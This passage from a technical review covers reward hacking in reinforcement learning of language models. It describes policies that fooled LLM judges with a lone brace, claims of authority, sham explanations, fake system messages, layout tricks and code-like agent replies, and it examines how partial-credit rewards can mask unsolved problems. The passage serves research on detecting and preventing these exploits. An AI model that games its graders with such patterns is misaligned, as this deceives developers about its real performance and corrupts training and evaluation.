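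The brace example suggests why this design might help, since the judge went wrong while reasoning, when it invented a set that wasn't in the answer. But xVerify-3B-Ia is also twice the size of the hacked judge and learned from different data, and this was a single run. The run is good evidence for xVerify-3B-Ia and weaker evidence for discriminative judges in general.

GPT-4o is also a fallible judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes another training run that reinforced meaningless patterns, and reports that a bare colon often gets a wrong answer past a judge, including GPT-4o. If GPT-4o accepted some of the braces, the score it gave was too high and the real gap was wider than measured. Benchmark scores fell too, so the decline is unlikely to be an error in GPT-4o's grading.

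Penalizing drift did not stop the hacking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), even though a policy that writes braces has drifted a long way. The paper tried four penalty strengths with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policies hacked the judge in similar ways at every strength.

### From 5 to 95 percent on questions outside training

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes the other case, which turned up by accident in 16 runs that combined four base models with four reward mixtures. The aim was to train models to abstain on unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or ordinary factual questions. In 12 of the runs, some or all of the reward came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require several facts. GPT-4o compared every HotpotQA answer with the reference answer, using the long grading prompt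 that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. An answer scored 1 if the verdict was "correct" and 0 otherwise.

Su tracked each run's performance on samples of 150 questions from several test sets, including SimpleQA, which none of the runs trained on. GPT-4o graded the answers to these questions too.

Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked unremarkable. The other run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. The share of SimpleQA answers that the judge accepted stayed near 5 percent for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95 percent within a few hundred more. The share it accepted on HotpotQA rose from about 30 percent to about 95 percent over the same period.

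The gain on new questions should have raised suspicion here, because a model can't work out an obscure fact by practising on unrelated questions. Developers often take such a gain as a sign of real learning. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured what carries over to new questions in 814 runs with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even when a true answer key supplied the rewards, training corrected only about 1.5 answers per hundred on new questions and spoiled 1.3 that had been right. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model mostly repeated it only for that question.

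The form of an answer carried over much better. In all eight of Yue and Vance's runs with a grader that rewarded length, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions. Testing on new questions can therefore reveal that a policy has memorized its training set, but if the same judge grades the answers, the test can't detect a style which that judge overrates everywhere. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relies mainly on held-out questions to check its own training run, but it grades them with the same judge and acknowledges that it has no measurements with a different one yet.

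Su's second check was a string match that looked for the reference answer, or its significant words, anywhere in the response. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 percent of the answers, but only 6.7 percent passed the string match. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7 percent as a share of the accepted answers, but the table gives it as a share of all 150.) GPT-4o accepted 47 answers, of which 40 failed the string match. It had accepted eight of the untrained model's answers, of which one failed. The number of answers that passed both checks was therefore seven both before and after training, and the entire increase in accepted answers came from answers that failed the string match. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7 percent of the answers, and 16.0 percent passed the string match.

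The trained policy's answers were much longer and had a distinctive layout, with headings, bold text, bullet points and labelled blocks such as "Key context:" and "Final Answer:". On HotpotQA, 59 percent of them had third-level headings, against at most 22 percent in any other run, and 55 percent had a "Key context" section, against at most 13 percent. Su treats these features as formatting that doesn't change the facts, which seems too narrow. Su also calls the context sections fabricated, and invented background could make a wrong answer more convincing in a way that a heading can't.

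Su then tested whether GPT-4o had simply been inconsistent by having it grade the same answers five more times. It accepted 32.0 to 34.0 percent of them on SimpleQA, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 48.7 to 51.3 percent on HotpotQA. Between 95 and 97 percent of the answers got the same grade all five times.

This rules out random noise but can't reveal a consistent bias. Suppose that the share a judge accepts equals the true accuracy plus a bias $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ gradings is then

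$$\text{accuracy} + b + \text{noise with standard deviation } \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging five gradings reduces the noise from 0.9 points to about 0.4 but doesn't change $b$. If $b$ is around 25 points, it will still be around 25 after a thousand gradings. Agreement between gradings may even be a bad sign during training, because the planted "python" keyword did the most damage when the grader rewarded it every time.

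Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Yue and Vance compared judges from four laboratories on factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. Those errors are false negatives, while the errors in Su's run were false positives, but they show how often separate judges can make the same mistakes.

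Su tested the effect of layout directly by having GPT-4o rewrite existing answers with headings and bullet points. Su told it to keep the answers themselves the same, then graded the new versions. A second round used GPT-5 for the rewriting. The table shows the percentage of answers that the GPT-4o judge accepted.

| Policy and test set | Original | After GPT-4o's rewrite | After GPT-5's rewrite |
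|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA-only run, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA-only run, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

GPT-4o's rewrite more than tripled the untrained model's score on SimpleQA. Su concludes that GPT-4o overrates structured answers, and that the trained policy gained little from the rewrite because its layout already suited the judge. Three of the policy's four results fit this explanation, but on SimpleQA the rewrite raised the policy's score by 10.0 points, nearly as much as it raised the untrained model's.

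A more serious gap in the test is that GPT-4o or GPT-5 could have corrected an answer while tidying it up, since both have far more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter model. Some of the higher scores might therefore be deserved. Running the string match again on the rewritten answers would have shown whether this happened, but Su reports no such check. Grading the trained policy's answers with the headings and context sections removed would also have been useful. The experiment makes a bias toward layout likely but doesn't show how large it is.

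The string match can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, or pass a wrong answer that happens to mention it, but neither error seems able to explain this result. Across the three other models in Su's SimpleQA table, the string match failed to find the reference in about five of the 21 answers that GPT-4o accepted, compared with 40 of 47 for the suspect run. Longer answers are also more likely to include the right words by accident, which would make 6.7 percent an overestimate.

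The size of the effect at its peak is much less clear. The training curve reached about 95 percent, while the fixed sample from the end of training gives 31.3 percent, and Su doesn't explain the difference. So the policy fooled the judge on a large share of questions, but we can't conclude that it did so on nearly all of them.

Su has since replaced the judge with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem again in many later runs. The long prompt may have caused the problem, but Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0 and cut its maximum reply length from ten tokens to four. Su doesn't report rerunning the original configuration with the old judge to see whether the jump would recur.

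The jump was also rare, occurring in one of the 12 runs that trained on HotpotQA rewards. If each such run had a 1-in-12 chance of going wrong, ten later runs would all be clean 42 percent of the time even if the new judge were no better. That figure drops below 5 percent only with at least 35 runs, and Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so a more gradual exploit could raise both scores without looking odd.

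### An agent that sent code instead of an answer

Both of these policies answered questions, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Meta with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents work in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and ten other apps. The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list that human annotators prepared. Code checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text.

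An action has to pass both checks, so unlike in the mathematics run, the code can reject an answer that the judge would accept. But this protects the grader only where the code has something to check. In the search tasks, the agent can look up anything without being graded on it, and then sends the user a single message with the answer. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how the judge grades that message.

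When Froger and colleagues used this grader as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like text, which the judge accepted. In one task, which asked for the most frequent contact in the user's calendar, the agent replied with a long series of nested conditions that contained no usable answer, and the judge accepted it. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the exploit in later experiments.

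Froger and colleagues don't report how often the trick worked or how it affected the reward curve. On 450 agent runs that they had labelled by hand, the grader reached a precision of 0.99, while a language model that judged the whole record by itself reached 0.53. But those runs came from various models attempting the tasks, and the grader may be less precise when a model is training against it. The earlier mathematics judge also did well on answers from a model that wasn't training against it.

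*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a policy that raised its scores by adding assurances that an operation had succeeded, or by repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. Its developers responded by having a program determine a fixed share of the reward. The judge can still overrate such phrases, but a policy that relies on them alone loses the program's share of the reward.

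## Which of a judge's weaknesses a model learns to use

In Huang and colleagues' training runs, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version of their judge but not the original. Both versions accept nonsense fairly often in a direct test, and the fine-tuned one is more accurate on ordinary answers. So a developer can't predict from a list of a judge's weaknesses alone which of them a policy will find, or whether it will find any.

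### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

Huang and colleagues tested judges on 471 problems from DeepScaleR, pairing each problem with one answer without a solution from each of 13 categories. Some answers were only symbols or random characters. Others claimed to be correct, using a word of approval, an appeal to authority or a sham explanation. The rest gave the judge fake system messages or instructions, or wrote a favourable verdict in markup, unusual lettering or another language. The table shows the percentage of these answers that some of the judges marked correct.

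| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Average over 13 categories | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 2.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72 | 12.0 | 37.8 |
| Original judge | 1.5 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 1.5 | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| general-verifier | 1.5 | 7.7 | 28.5 |
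| xVerify | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify | 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The two xVerify models are discriminative, while all the other judges write out reasoning before giving a verdict, and a worthless answer can steer that reasoning. Huang and colleagues also suspect that training a model only to separate right from wrong teaches it to ignore irrelevant features. Both xVerify models come from one family, so something else about their training could explain the difference. Their size can't explain it, because the smallest judge in the table was the hardest to fool.

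Larger judges generally did better, but not always. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted 16.6 percent of the sham explanations, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted none. The largest mathematics model accepted about twice as many worthless answers as the smallest general one.

A judge that does well on one test may not do well on another. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4 percent of the lone symbols in Huang and colleagues' test, but Gupta and Joshi cite a different test in which it accepted symbols and stock opening phrases 66.8 percent of the time on average. Huang and colleagues' prompt told the judge to reject nonsense, which may account for some of the difference.

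These averages don't explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original one. The original judge accepted 12.3 percent of the worthless answers, which should be plenty for a policy to exploit. Random characters were one of the two main exploits against the fine-tuned judge, even though fine-tuning had roughly halved their acceptance rate, from 20.8 to 10.6 percent. A weak policy, which Huang and colleagues suspect, isn't a convincing explanation either, because the same base model exploited the fine-tuned judge and writing a single brace takes no mathematical skill.

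### Common patterns and accepted patterns

A simpler explanation comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy happens to write it and the judge then accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the pattern's propensity, the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of that pattern, and the FPR is measured on that pattern alone. Multiplying the exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

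In one run, with 256 answers per step, the policy sometimes claimed without support that the answer was correct and sometimes gave a sham explanation.

| | Claim of authority | Sham explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected number per step | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Share that the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
| **Expected rewards per step** | **3.3** | **1.4** |

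The policy exploited the claim of authority first, by step 60. This pattern was more than three times as common as the sham explanation, so it earned over twice as many rewards. Someone who tested only the judge would have identified the sham explanation as the main danger.

This fits what Egashira and colleagues found with planted phrases, where a phrase's frequency helped determine whether it ruined the policy. Exposure leaves out the other factor they identified, conditional advantage. Exposure alone is still a reasonable guide to the patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied, since an answer consisting only of a symbol or an assertion is never right. It would be a worse guide to something like a layout, because Egashira and colleagues found that even rare phrases could spread when they tended to accompany correct work.

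### Predicting the first exploit

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used seven judges, including the original and fine-tuned judges from Huang and colleagues. They looked for 14 patterns: the 13 categories above plus answers consisting only of a phrase that introduces reasoning. A hidden program checked the answers but had no effect on the reward.

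The model rarely produced these patterns by itself, so the experimenters taught it to by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with worthless answers that contained the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. The experimenters trained three versions of the model and rotated these percentages, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage. This let them vary how common a pattern was while the judge's acceptance rate stayed the same.

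There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three versions of the model and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy;
- nine runs used the three remaining judges on hard problems;
- three control runs used models fine-tuned without any worthless answers.

Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues checked the policy by having it answer 100 separate problems twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

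This happened in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false positive rate and its frequency. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the most common in only two. In five runs it was neither.

They also measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 core runs, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Exposure reached 0.974, the false positive rate alone 0.937 and propensity alone 0.847. The gap between the first two looks small because many patterns are easy to rule out, since a judge that never accepts a pattern can't reward it. The 12-to-6 count is a better measure of what exposure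 adds.

Lyu and colleagues also tried ranking the patterns by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, assuming that a less accurate judge is easier to exploit. This gave an AUROC of 0.379, worse than guessing, so accuracy did not help in choosing a safe judge. The comparison included only four judges, all at least 93 percent accurate, which is too little evidence to conclude that more accurate judges are easier to exploit.

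A judge's overall false positive rate doesn't show whether it makes the same errors on different problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates the effect of shared errors with 64 prompts, on each of which the grader accepts exactly one wrong answer. The experiment varies how many prompts have the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the overall rate fixed. All the prompts update the same weights, so training on prompts where the grader accepts this answer makes it more likely on every prompt, while training on prompts where the grader rejects it makes it less likely. A model therefore learns an answer that the grader accepts on most problems much more easily than 64 unrelated ones.

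The 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three versions of the model. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own version and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure and one of the simpler scores ranked differently, and recorded their predictions before training. In four of these runs, including the one worked through above, the simpler score was the false positive rate. In the other two, the policy wrote fake system messages slightly more often than sham explanations, but the judge accepted the explanations three times as often. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

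Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In a fit to the main runs, the step number of the first exploit is about 280 divided by the expected rewards per step. For the run with 3.3 expected rewards per step, the fit predicted step 82, with a 90 percent window from 44 to 153. In all six runs, the first exploit came earlier than the central prediction but within the wide 90 percent window.

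The experiment also partly resolves Huang and colleagues' puzzle. On hard problems, the policy found an exploit in all three runs against the fine-tuned judge and in one of three against the original. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so the difference must come from the judges. Huang and colleagues had drawn each answer at random from its category, which put the two judges close together on lone symbols, at 29.5 and 23.6 percent. On the brace alone, the symbol the policy used, Lyu and colleagues measured 63 percent for the fine-tuned judge and 13 percent for the original, a large difference that the category averages had hidden.

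This explains the brace better than it explains the random characters. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because Lyu and colleagues didn't give the judges the same prompt.

### Why only the hard problems produced exploits

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. It never did so on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in the other five it did not exploit the judge at all.

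The judges weren't more lenient on hard problems. They accepted the planted patterns at the same average rate, 14.7 percent, on both sets. What differed was how much each acceptance was worth under GRPO. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, $q = 1/8$ and that answer gets an advantage of about 2.47. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer gets only about 0.35. In the first ten steps, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would still have been about two to one.

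This factor alone seems too small to explain why some patterns with high exposure on the easy problems didn't spread at all. The rest of the explanation is that the judge also rejects a pattern some of the time, and those rejections count against it. A pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. The claim of authority, with an acceptance rate of 61 percent, was far above average on hard problems. On easy problems, where ordinary working passes about as often, it would have gained nothing. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

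The same condition explains the one wrong prediction in another set of four runs, in which a rule blocked one pattern to imitate a patch. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three runs. In the fourth, it predicted a pattern the judge accepted 30 percent of the time, but the judge already accepted 26 percent of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

The two problem sets also came from different mixtures of sources, and Lyu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with a single source. But the gap in acceptance rates remained among problems from DeepScaleR alone, so the difference in sources probably isn't the main cause.

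Models can also be more likely to try an exploit when a problem is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with deliberate loopholes. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder. The models weren't being trained, so GRPO's advantages can't be the cause. In a training run, this tendency would make exploits more frequent on hard problems, in addition to the larger reward for each success.

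### How a second pattern can take over

Exposure predicts only the first exploit a model learns. In six of the runs with planted patterns, a second exploit appeared later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the pattern that had spread first.

This follows from the formula for the average advantage. Early in a run, most answers are ordinary attempts at hard problems, and the judge accepts about a fifth of them. Many patterns are accepted more often than that, so the one that collects rewards fastest spreads first. As it becomes common in the groups, the average acceptance rate $q$ rises toward the pattern's own rate. Answers that use it are then compared mostly with each other and gain almost nothing, while a pattern with a higher acceptance rate is still above average.

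In two of the runs with two planted patterns, the policy first exploited a lone symbol, which the judge accepted 69 percent of the time, and later switched to a stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted 86 percent of the time. The phrase started with roughly a third of the symbol's exposure, but once the symbol dominated, the phrase had an advantage of about 17 percentage points in acceptance. The phrase passed the threshold for exploitation 10 steps after the symbol in one run and 130 steps after it in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the symbol in both.

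For the second pattern to take over, the policy must also keep producing it. In the run tabulated earlier, the judge accepted sham explanations at a higher rate than claims of authority, but the policy stopped producing sham explanations before that higher rate could make them more common, and claims of authority remained dominant to the end.

It is risky to treat low exposure as a sign of safety. In the main runs, no pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step became an exploit. But in the runs with two planted patterns, three patterns took over after starting with only 0.89 to 1.46, and they spread after another exploit had changed the competition. Blocking the first exploit didn't solve the problem in the two runs where Lyu and colleagues tried it. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

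### What happens without planted patterns

Before any planting, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled answers matched one of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure of any first exploit. No exploit appeared within 300 steps in the three control runs. In a separate run without planting, against the fine-tuned judge that had failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment, only five of 76,800 answers matched a pattern.

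The experiment therefore shows which habit a policy will exploit when it already has several, but provides little evidence about how a policy acquires one. Planting habits also isn't very realistic, since worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, although their share was below 4 percent in the six later runs.

Exploits can appear without planting, as they did for Huang and colleagues. Their policy was a larger model and wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many, so a rare string had many more chances to appear. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. It mostly settled on empty answers, within about 170 steps. If the same policy and judge can produce exploitation in one run and not in another, a prediction made before training can give only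 a probability that exploitation will happen at all.

Measuring exposure also requires knowing what to look for. Lyu and colleagues' detectors recognize 14 patterns and deliberately ignore any answer with real mathematical work in it. That excludes the exploits in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), where the judges saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer. After training, most of the errors they accepted were fluent solutions containing a mistake. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted one that set out the sum 5 + 8 + 28 correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In this setting, a policy writes plausible wrong solutions from the beginning and the judge already accepts some of them, so the policy doesn't have to discover a strange string that fools the judge.

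Wang's experiment also gives some evidence on whether stronger policies are better at finding a judge's weaknesses. It trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. In a comparison chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead in ability over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if relative ability were the main factor. How far a judge was eventually fooled depended more on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Wang had too few pairings to formally separate the two explanations, and both policies were weak, so a much stronger policy might still find weaknesses that these missed.

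## What partial credit and lenient scoring hide

A judge misleads developers when it accepts wrong answers, but a soft score can mislead them even when every test result behind it is correct. If a program passes nine of its ten unit tests, 0.9 is an accurate score, but the program doesn't work. An average over thousands of such scores looks like success even though none of the programs work. Developers take this risk because soft scores solve a problem in training.

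### Groups in which every answer fails

An all-or-nothing grader gives the policy no training signal when every answer in a group fails, which is common in programming. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 competition problems, allowing up to four attempts at each, with test feedback between attempts. When the reward was 1 for passing the whole test suite and 0 otherwise, all the rewards were typically identical in 60 to 70 percent of groups. Partial credit can separate a program that passes six tests from one that passes two, which leaves far fewer groups with identical rewards.

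In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest comparison of binary and dense rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent looks up orders and changes a shop's database for a simulated customer. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. The binary reward was 1 for a fully correct result and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward gave credit for progress on individual database fields. For each of five random seeds, they collected one batch of attempts and trained every version on it.

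| Reward | Score on new tasks | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.522 | |
| All or nothing | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Continuous | 0.563 | +0.041 |

The continuous reward beat the binary one by 0.079, with a 95 percent interval from 0.009 to 0.149. Training with the binary reward left the model worse than its starting point on four of the five seeds. A reward with three score levels kept 96 percent of the advantage over binary reward, so finer gradations added very little beyond telling some failures apart from others.

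It's a bit odd that the binary reward made the model worse instead of just improving it less. This may be because Zhou and colleagues capped the size of each update, and every version hit the cap. The binary version therefore changed the weights as much as the others did, but based on fewer informative groups.

The benchmark's official success rate, which counts only complete successes, was also 5.2 points higher with the dense reward. This matters because the scores in the table give partial credit, and so might favour a model trained on it. A more serious limit is that the experiment covers a single policy update. Zhou and colleagues chose this because after the first update each policy starts to write its own training data, and the comparison no longer isolates the reward. But a policy can't discover and exploit a weak score in one update, so the result is good evidence that partial credit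 helps a policy get started and very little evidence of its effects by step 500.

Partial credit can also do harm when it is concentrated on one turn. A successful retail task takes five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups that leave the database unchanged. In 98 percent of the attempts, all the measurable progress came in the single turn when the agent wrote to the database. When Zhou and colleagues gave that turn all the credit, the model scored 0.053 lower than when they spread the same credit over every turn, and slightly lower than the untrained model. Crediting random turns was about as bad. They conclude that the harm comes from concentrating the credit, since a policy can't make the right change without the lookups before it.

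### A high average with nothing solved

Suppose every programming problem has ten unit tests and the reward is the fraction passed. A policy whose programs pass nine tests on every problem gets an average reward of 0.9 without solving any of the problems. Another policy fully solves half of the problems and fails every test on the rest, so it averages 0.5. A developer who picks the policy with the higher reward would therefore pick the one that never wrote a working program.

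Let $s$ be the share of problems solved and $f$ the average fraction of tests passed on the others. The average reward is

$$F = s + (1-s)f$$

A run can raise $F$ through $f$ alone, and can even lose solved problems on the way, as in this invented example:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved, $s$ | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fraction passed on the rest, $f$ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Average reward, $F$** | **0.58** | **0.76** |

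With partial credit, reward can rise while accuracy falls even if the grader stays the same. With an all-or-nothing judge, this requires a change in at least one error rate. A developer who audited every unit test would find no mistakes, because the tests give correct results but adding them up produces a score that doesn't match the goal. Rubric scores have the same property, since they also add up separate criteria.

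The average does put some limits on the share solved. An unsolved problem has at least one failed test out of $n$, so

$$1 - n(1-F) \;\le\; s \;\le\; F$$

With ten tests per problem, an average pass fraction of 0.95 guarantees that the policy solves at least half of the problems. With 100 tests per problem, a policy could reach the same average without solving any, and only an average above 0.99 would guarantee that it solved some. Suites of that size are normal. Wang and colleagues count a mean of 96 tests per problem in CodeContests and 100 in LeetCodeDataset. Adding tests makes a strict grader harder to fool, but it also reduces the share of solved problems that a high average pass fraction guarantees.

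Partial credit also changes what GRPO reinforces. Take a group of eight programs in which one passes all ten tests, four pass nine, and three pass two. The mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The correct program gets an advantage of 0.94, each near miss gets 0.67, and each bad program gets −1.20. Together, the four near misses get almost three times as much reinforcement as the correct program. Under an all-or-nothing grader, the correct program would get 2.47 and each near miss would get −0.35, the same as the bad programs.

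A developer may want this if passing nine tests is a step toward passing ten. But it's a problem if the near misses use a method that can never pass the last test, such as a brute-force search that is too slow for the largest input. Egashira and colleagues' policies got stuck in a similar way when the grader accepted answers within 10 percent of the right value.

GRPO's rescaling gives some protection later in training. When seven programs in a group pass nine of ten tests and one passes all ten, the correct program gets as large an advantage as it would from an all-or-nothing grader. This helps only if the policy produces a correct program.

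Strict scores can also misrepresent progress, because a policy can improve steadily while its strict score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. If a program passes each of ten tests independently with probability $q$, it passes all of them with probability $q^{10}$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the strict score goes from 0.1 to 11 percent, and when $q$ reaches 0.95, the score is 60 percent.

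In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size largely because they were measured with all-or-nothing metrics. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the improvement with size looked gradual. A flat score from a strict grader is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stopped learning. But nobody had trained those models to raise the partial-credit score. When that score is also the training reward, a smooth rise could reflect progress toward full solutions or only more near misses.

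### Why easy tests count for too much

The pass fraction treats every test equally, and most tests in a typical suite are easy. Wang and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a large set of programming problems, counting a test as easy if more than 80 percent of the model's programs passed it. On 53 percent of the problems, over 90 percent of the tests were easy before training, and more tests became easy during training.

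They write partial credit as a weighted sum. If $p_{ij}$ is 1 when program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise, the program's reward is

$$r_i = \sum_j w_j\, p_{ij}$$

The pass fraction gives every test the same weight. GRPO compares each program with the group average, $\sum_j w_j \rho_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight of test $j$ and $\rho_j$ is the share of programs in the group that pass it. Easy tests contribute most of this average because there are so many of them. A program can beat the average most easily by passing a few more easy tests than the rest of the group, while passing one hard test adds little to its score. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

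The bias comes from easy tests that some programs still fail, especially when a single bug makes a program fail many of them at once. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of the advantage, so a large number of easy tests isn't enough by itself to cause the bias.

Their correction, called VeRPO, gives each test the weight

$$w'_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

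Here $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with a pass rate close to $\rho_j$, so each test gets less weight when many others have similar pass rates. The numerator gives extra weight to tests that few programs pass, $\alpha$ controls how much, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. Program A passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, while program B passes 14 easy tests and both hard ones. A has the higher pass fraction, 0.90 to 0.80. Under VeRPO's weighting, if the easy tests all have the same pass rate, far from that of the hard ones, the 18 easy tests share a total weight of about 1, and so do the two hard tests. Leaving out the extra weight for difficulty, A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.78. It's debatable whether B is more promising, since it fails four easy tests. VeRPO therefore adds a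 second reward for passing the whole suite, which ties training to programs that work.

The table shows the percentage of Codeforces competition problems that Qwen3-8B solved after training with different rewards. Before training it solved 22.7 percent.

| Reward | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole suite only, standard GRPO | 31.6 |
| Whole suite only, VeRPO without its partial credit | 34.7 |
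| Pass fraction only | 29.4 |
| Pass fraction plus whole suite | 35.8 |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 37.6 |
| VeRPO's weighted tests plus whole suite | 40.4 |

On Codeforces, training only on the fraction of tests passed improved the model, but it scored 2.2 points lower than a model trained using standard GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. On four other benchmarks, the differences were smaller: it scored 0.9 and 1.5 points lower on two, and less than half a point higher on the other two. So the evidence that raw partial credit is worse than none is fairly weak outside Codeforces.

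Wang and colleagues report that VeRPO scores 8.8 points higher than their standard GRPO on Codeforces, but about 3 points of that gain remain without partial credit. VeRPO also scales advantages differently and prefers solutions that take fewer attempts, which may account for those 3 points. Adding credit for the plain fraction of tests passed to the version without partial credit gained only about 1 point, while adding credit with reweighted tests gained almost 6. Partial credit seems worth having here, provided easy tests don't dominate the score and full success still earns its own reward.

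### Training on a flawed score with an exact one alongside

Unit tests at least run the program the user wants, but many graded scores measure something that only tends to accompany quality. Developers usually can't tell how far that measure has drifted from quality during a training run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that let them measure this drift. They trained models with flawed graders while an exact grader scored every answer without affecting training.

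In this task, a list of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use, the target domain and the level of authorization. The model has to state the decision and cite the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, but no longer does if any feature is removed.

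The exact grader measures precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and recall $R$, the share of the best-matching reason that the model cites. It combines them as

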